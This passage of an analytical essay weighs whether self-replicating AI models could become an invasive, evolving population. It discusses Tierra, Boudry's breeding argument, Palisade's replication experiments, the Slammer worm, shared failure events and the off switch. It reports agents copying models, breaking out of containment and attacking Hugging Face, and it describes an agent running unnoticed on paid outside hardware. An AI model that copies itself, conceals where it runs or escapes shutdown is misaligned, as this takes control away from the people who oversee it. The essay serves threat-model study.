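The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* makes three points relevant to invasion dynamics. First, imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics and pesticides leave behind the most resistant bacteria and pests. Second, people have bred animals for traits that do not help them escape, whereas developers select AI for greater cognitive ability, which might. Third, an AI system could pass on improvements it had learned or designed, so it would not have to wait for random mutations.

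Experiments with simpler programs support the claim that software can evolve. In Tierra, a digital ecosystem from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions, and hosts then evolved resistance. But Tierra's designer had built in random errors, which supplied the variation that selection requires, and the programs never had to find machines or evade a defender.

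In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry argues that current AI development is much closer to breeding than to life in the wild. Even when many users modify an open-weight model for different purposes, people still choose which versions to keep, much as thousands of farmers once shaped crop varieties. He adds that greater ability need not bring a desire to escape. People have selected chess programs for skill for decades without making them harder to control.

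The chess example shows that skill alone does not produce attempts to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents that can run commands and obtain compute, since a chess program can do neither. Boudry also accepts that some AI systems will probably reproduce without human supervision eventually, through accident or malice, and that removing them completely would be very hard. The disagreement is mainly about how soon this will happen and how much damage it would cause.

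In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller and colleagues point out that models can already replicate, citing Palisade's experiments among others. They call the copying in those experiments unauthorized, but Palisade's researchers had instructed the agents to break in and copy a model. They concede that this replication is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

Slammer's identical instances showed that a population can invade without evolving. Evolution matters later, when the easy hosts are gone and defenders have responded. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria to distinguish controlled breeding from an open ecosystem. One possible criterion is whether a population can replace lost instances without an operator's help.

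### Defenders, shared failures and the off switch

The strongest case against the analogy is that copied models would face defenders who, unlike the predators and diseases that limit an introduced species, can study a new threat and distribute a countermeasure to millions of machines within days. Boudry compares runaway AI to computer viruses, some of which change their own code to evade detection. Defenders have answered each new kind of virus with better protection, and after decades neither side has won permanently.

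Boudry calls the history of computer worms and viruses a natural experiment in self-propagating software. It is good evidence that fast copying does not lead to unlimited growth, but defenders are only part of the reason. The Slammer worm stopped growing because it ran out of vulnerable machines. An agent that could look for new vulnerabilities would be less restricted, though it would also face defenders with AI tools.

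Shared points of failure may be a greater handicap. If each instance has a one-in-three chance of copying itself in each period and an independent 10% chance of being lost, a line started by one instance has a 26% chance of dying out. If there is instead a 10% chance in each period that one event removes all instances, the average growth is still 20% per period. But after 30 periods about 96% of such populations have died out, and the average is high only because the few that survive are very large.

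Starting with more founders gives no protection against an event that affects all the copies at once, such as a provider closing all the agents' accounts, a security tool recognizing their common harness, or a website withdrawing a file they all download. Animals face shared dangers too. A hard winter can kill most of a herd on one island, and spreading to other islands reduces that risk. Copies spread over several countries would be safer from a local power cut but would still share the same software.

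Owners can also switch a host off, which has no real parallel in a landscape. This defence is strong only when people know that the copies are running. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes an agent that arranges to run on an outside provider's hardware. If the bills are paid, or if the person paying does not know about the agent, nobody will think to unplug it.

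Others question whether the recent incidents reveal much about independent AI populations. The same article quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who says the agents did what their training had rewarded in very lax sandboxes (isolated test environments). Security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade calls the Hugging Face attack a case of negligence. Better isolation might have prevented it, but many species also reach new countries through negligence, and that has little bearing on how fast they can grow once they arrive.

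### Whether a wild population exists

As of 31 October 2026, no self-sustaining population of copied language models was known to exist in the wild. In May, Futurism quoted the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had used a local language model to spread malware in this way outside a laboratory. On 9 October, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that AI agents had already broken into outside systems and out of their containment, but he still classed full escape as hypothetical. At the end of October, Bonifacic also treated self-replicating AI as a future threat.

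The lack of reports is evidence against a fast-growing population. At the doubling time in Palisade's simulation, even a well-concealed population would have had thousands of instances within half a day, and one that began in September would have run out of hosts or attracted attention long ago. A few instances that barely replace their losses are much easier to miss. They would resemble a sleeper population, and an observer could not tell from their numbers alone whether they were about to grow.

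To show that a population of copied models sustains itself, investigators would need records of which instance set up which. They would also need evidence that new replicas appeared at least as fast as old ones disappeared, without anyone supplying hosts, money or fresh copies. Finding many unauthorized instances would not be enough, because an operator could have started all of them, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
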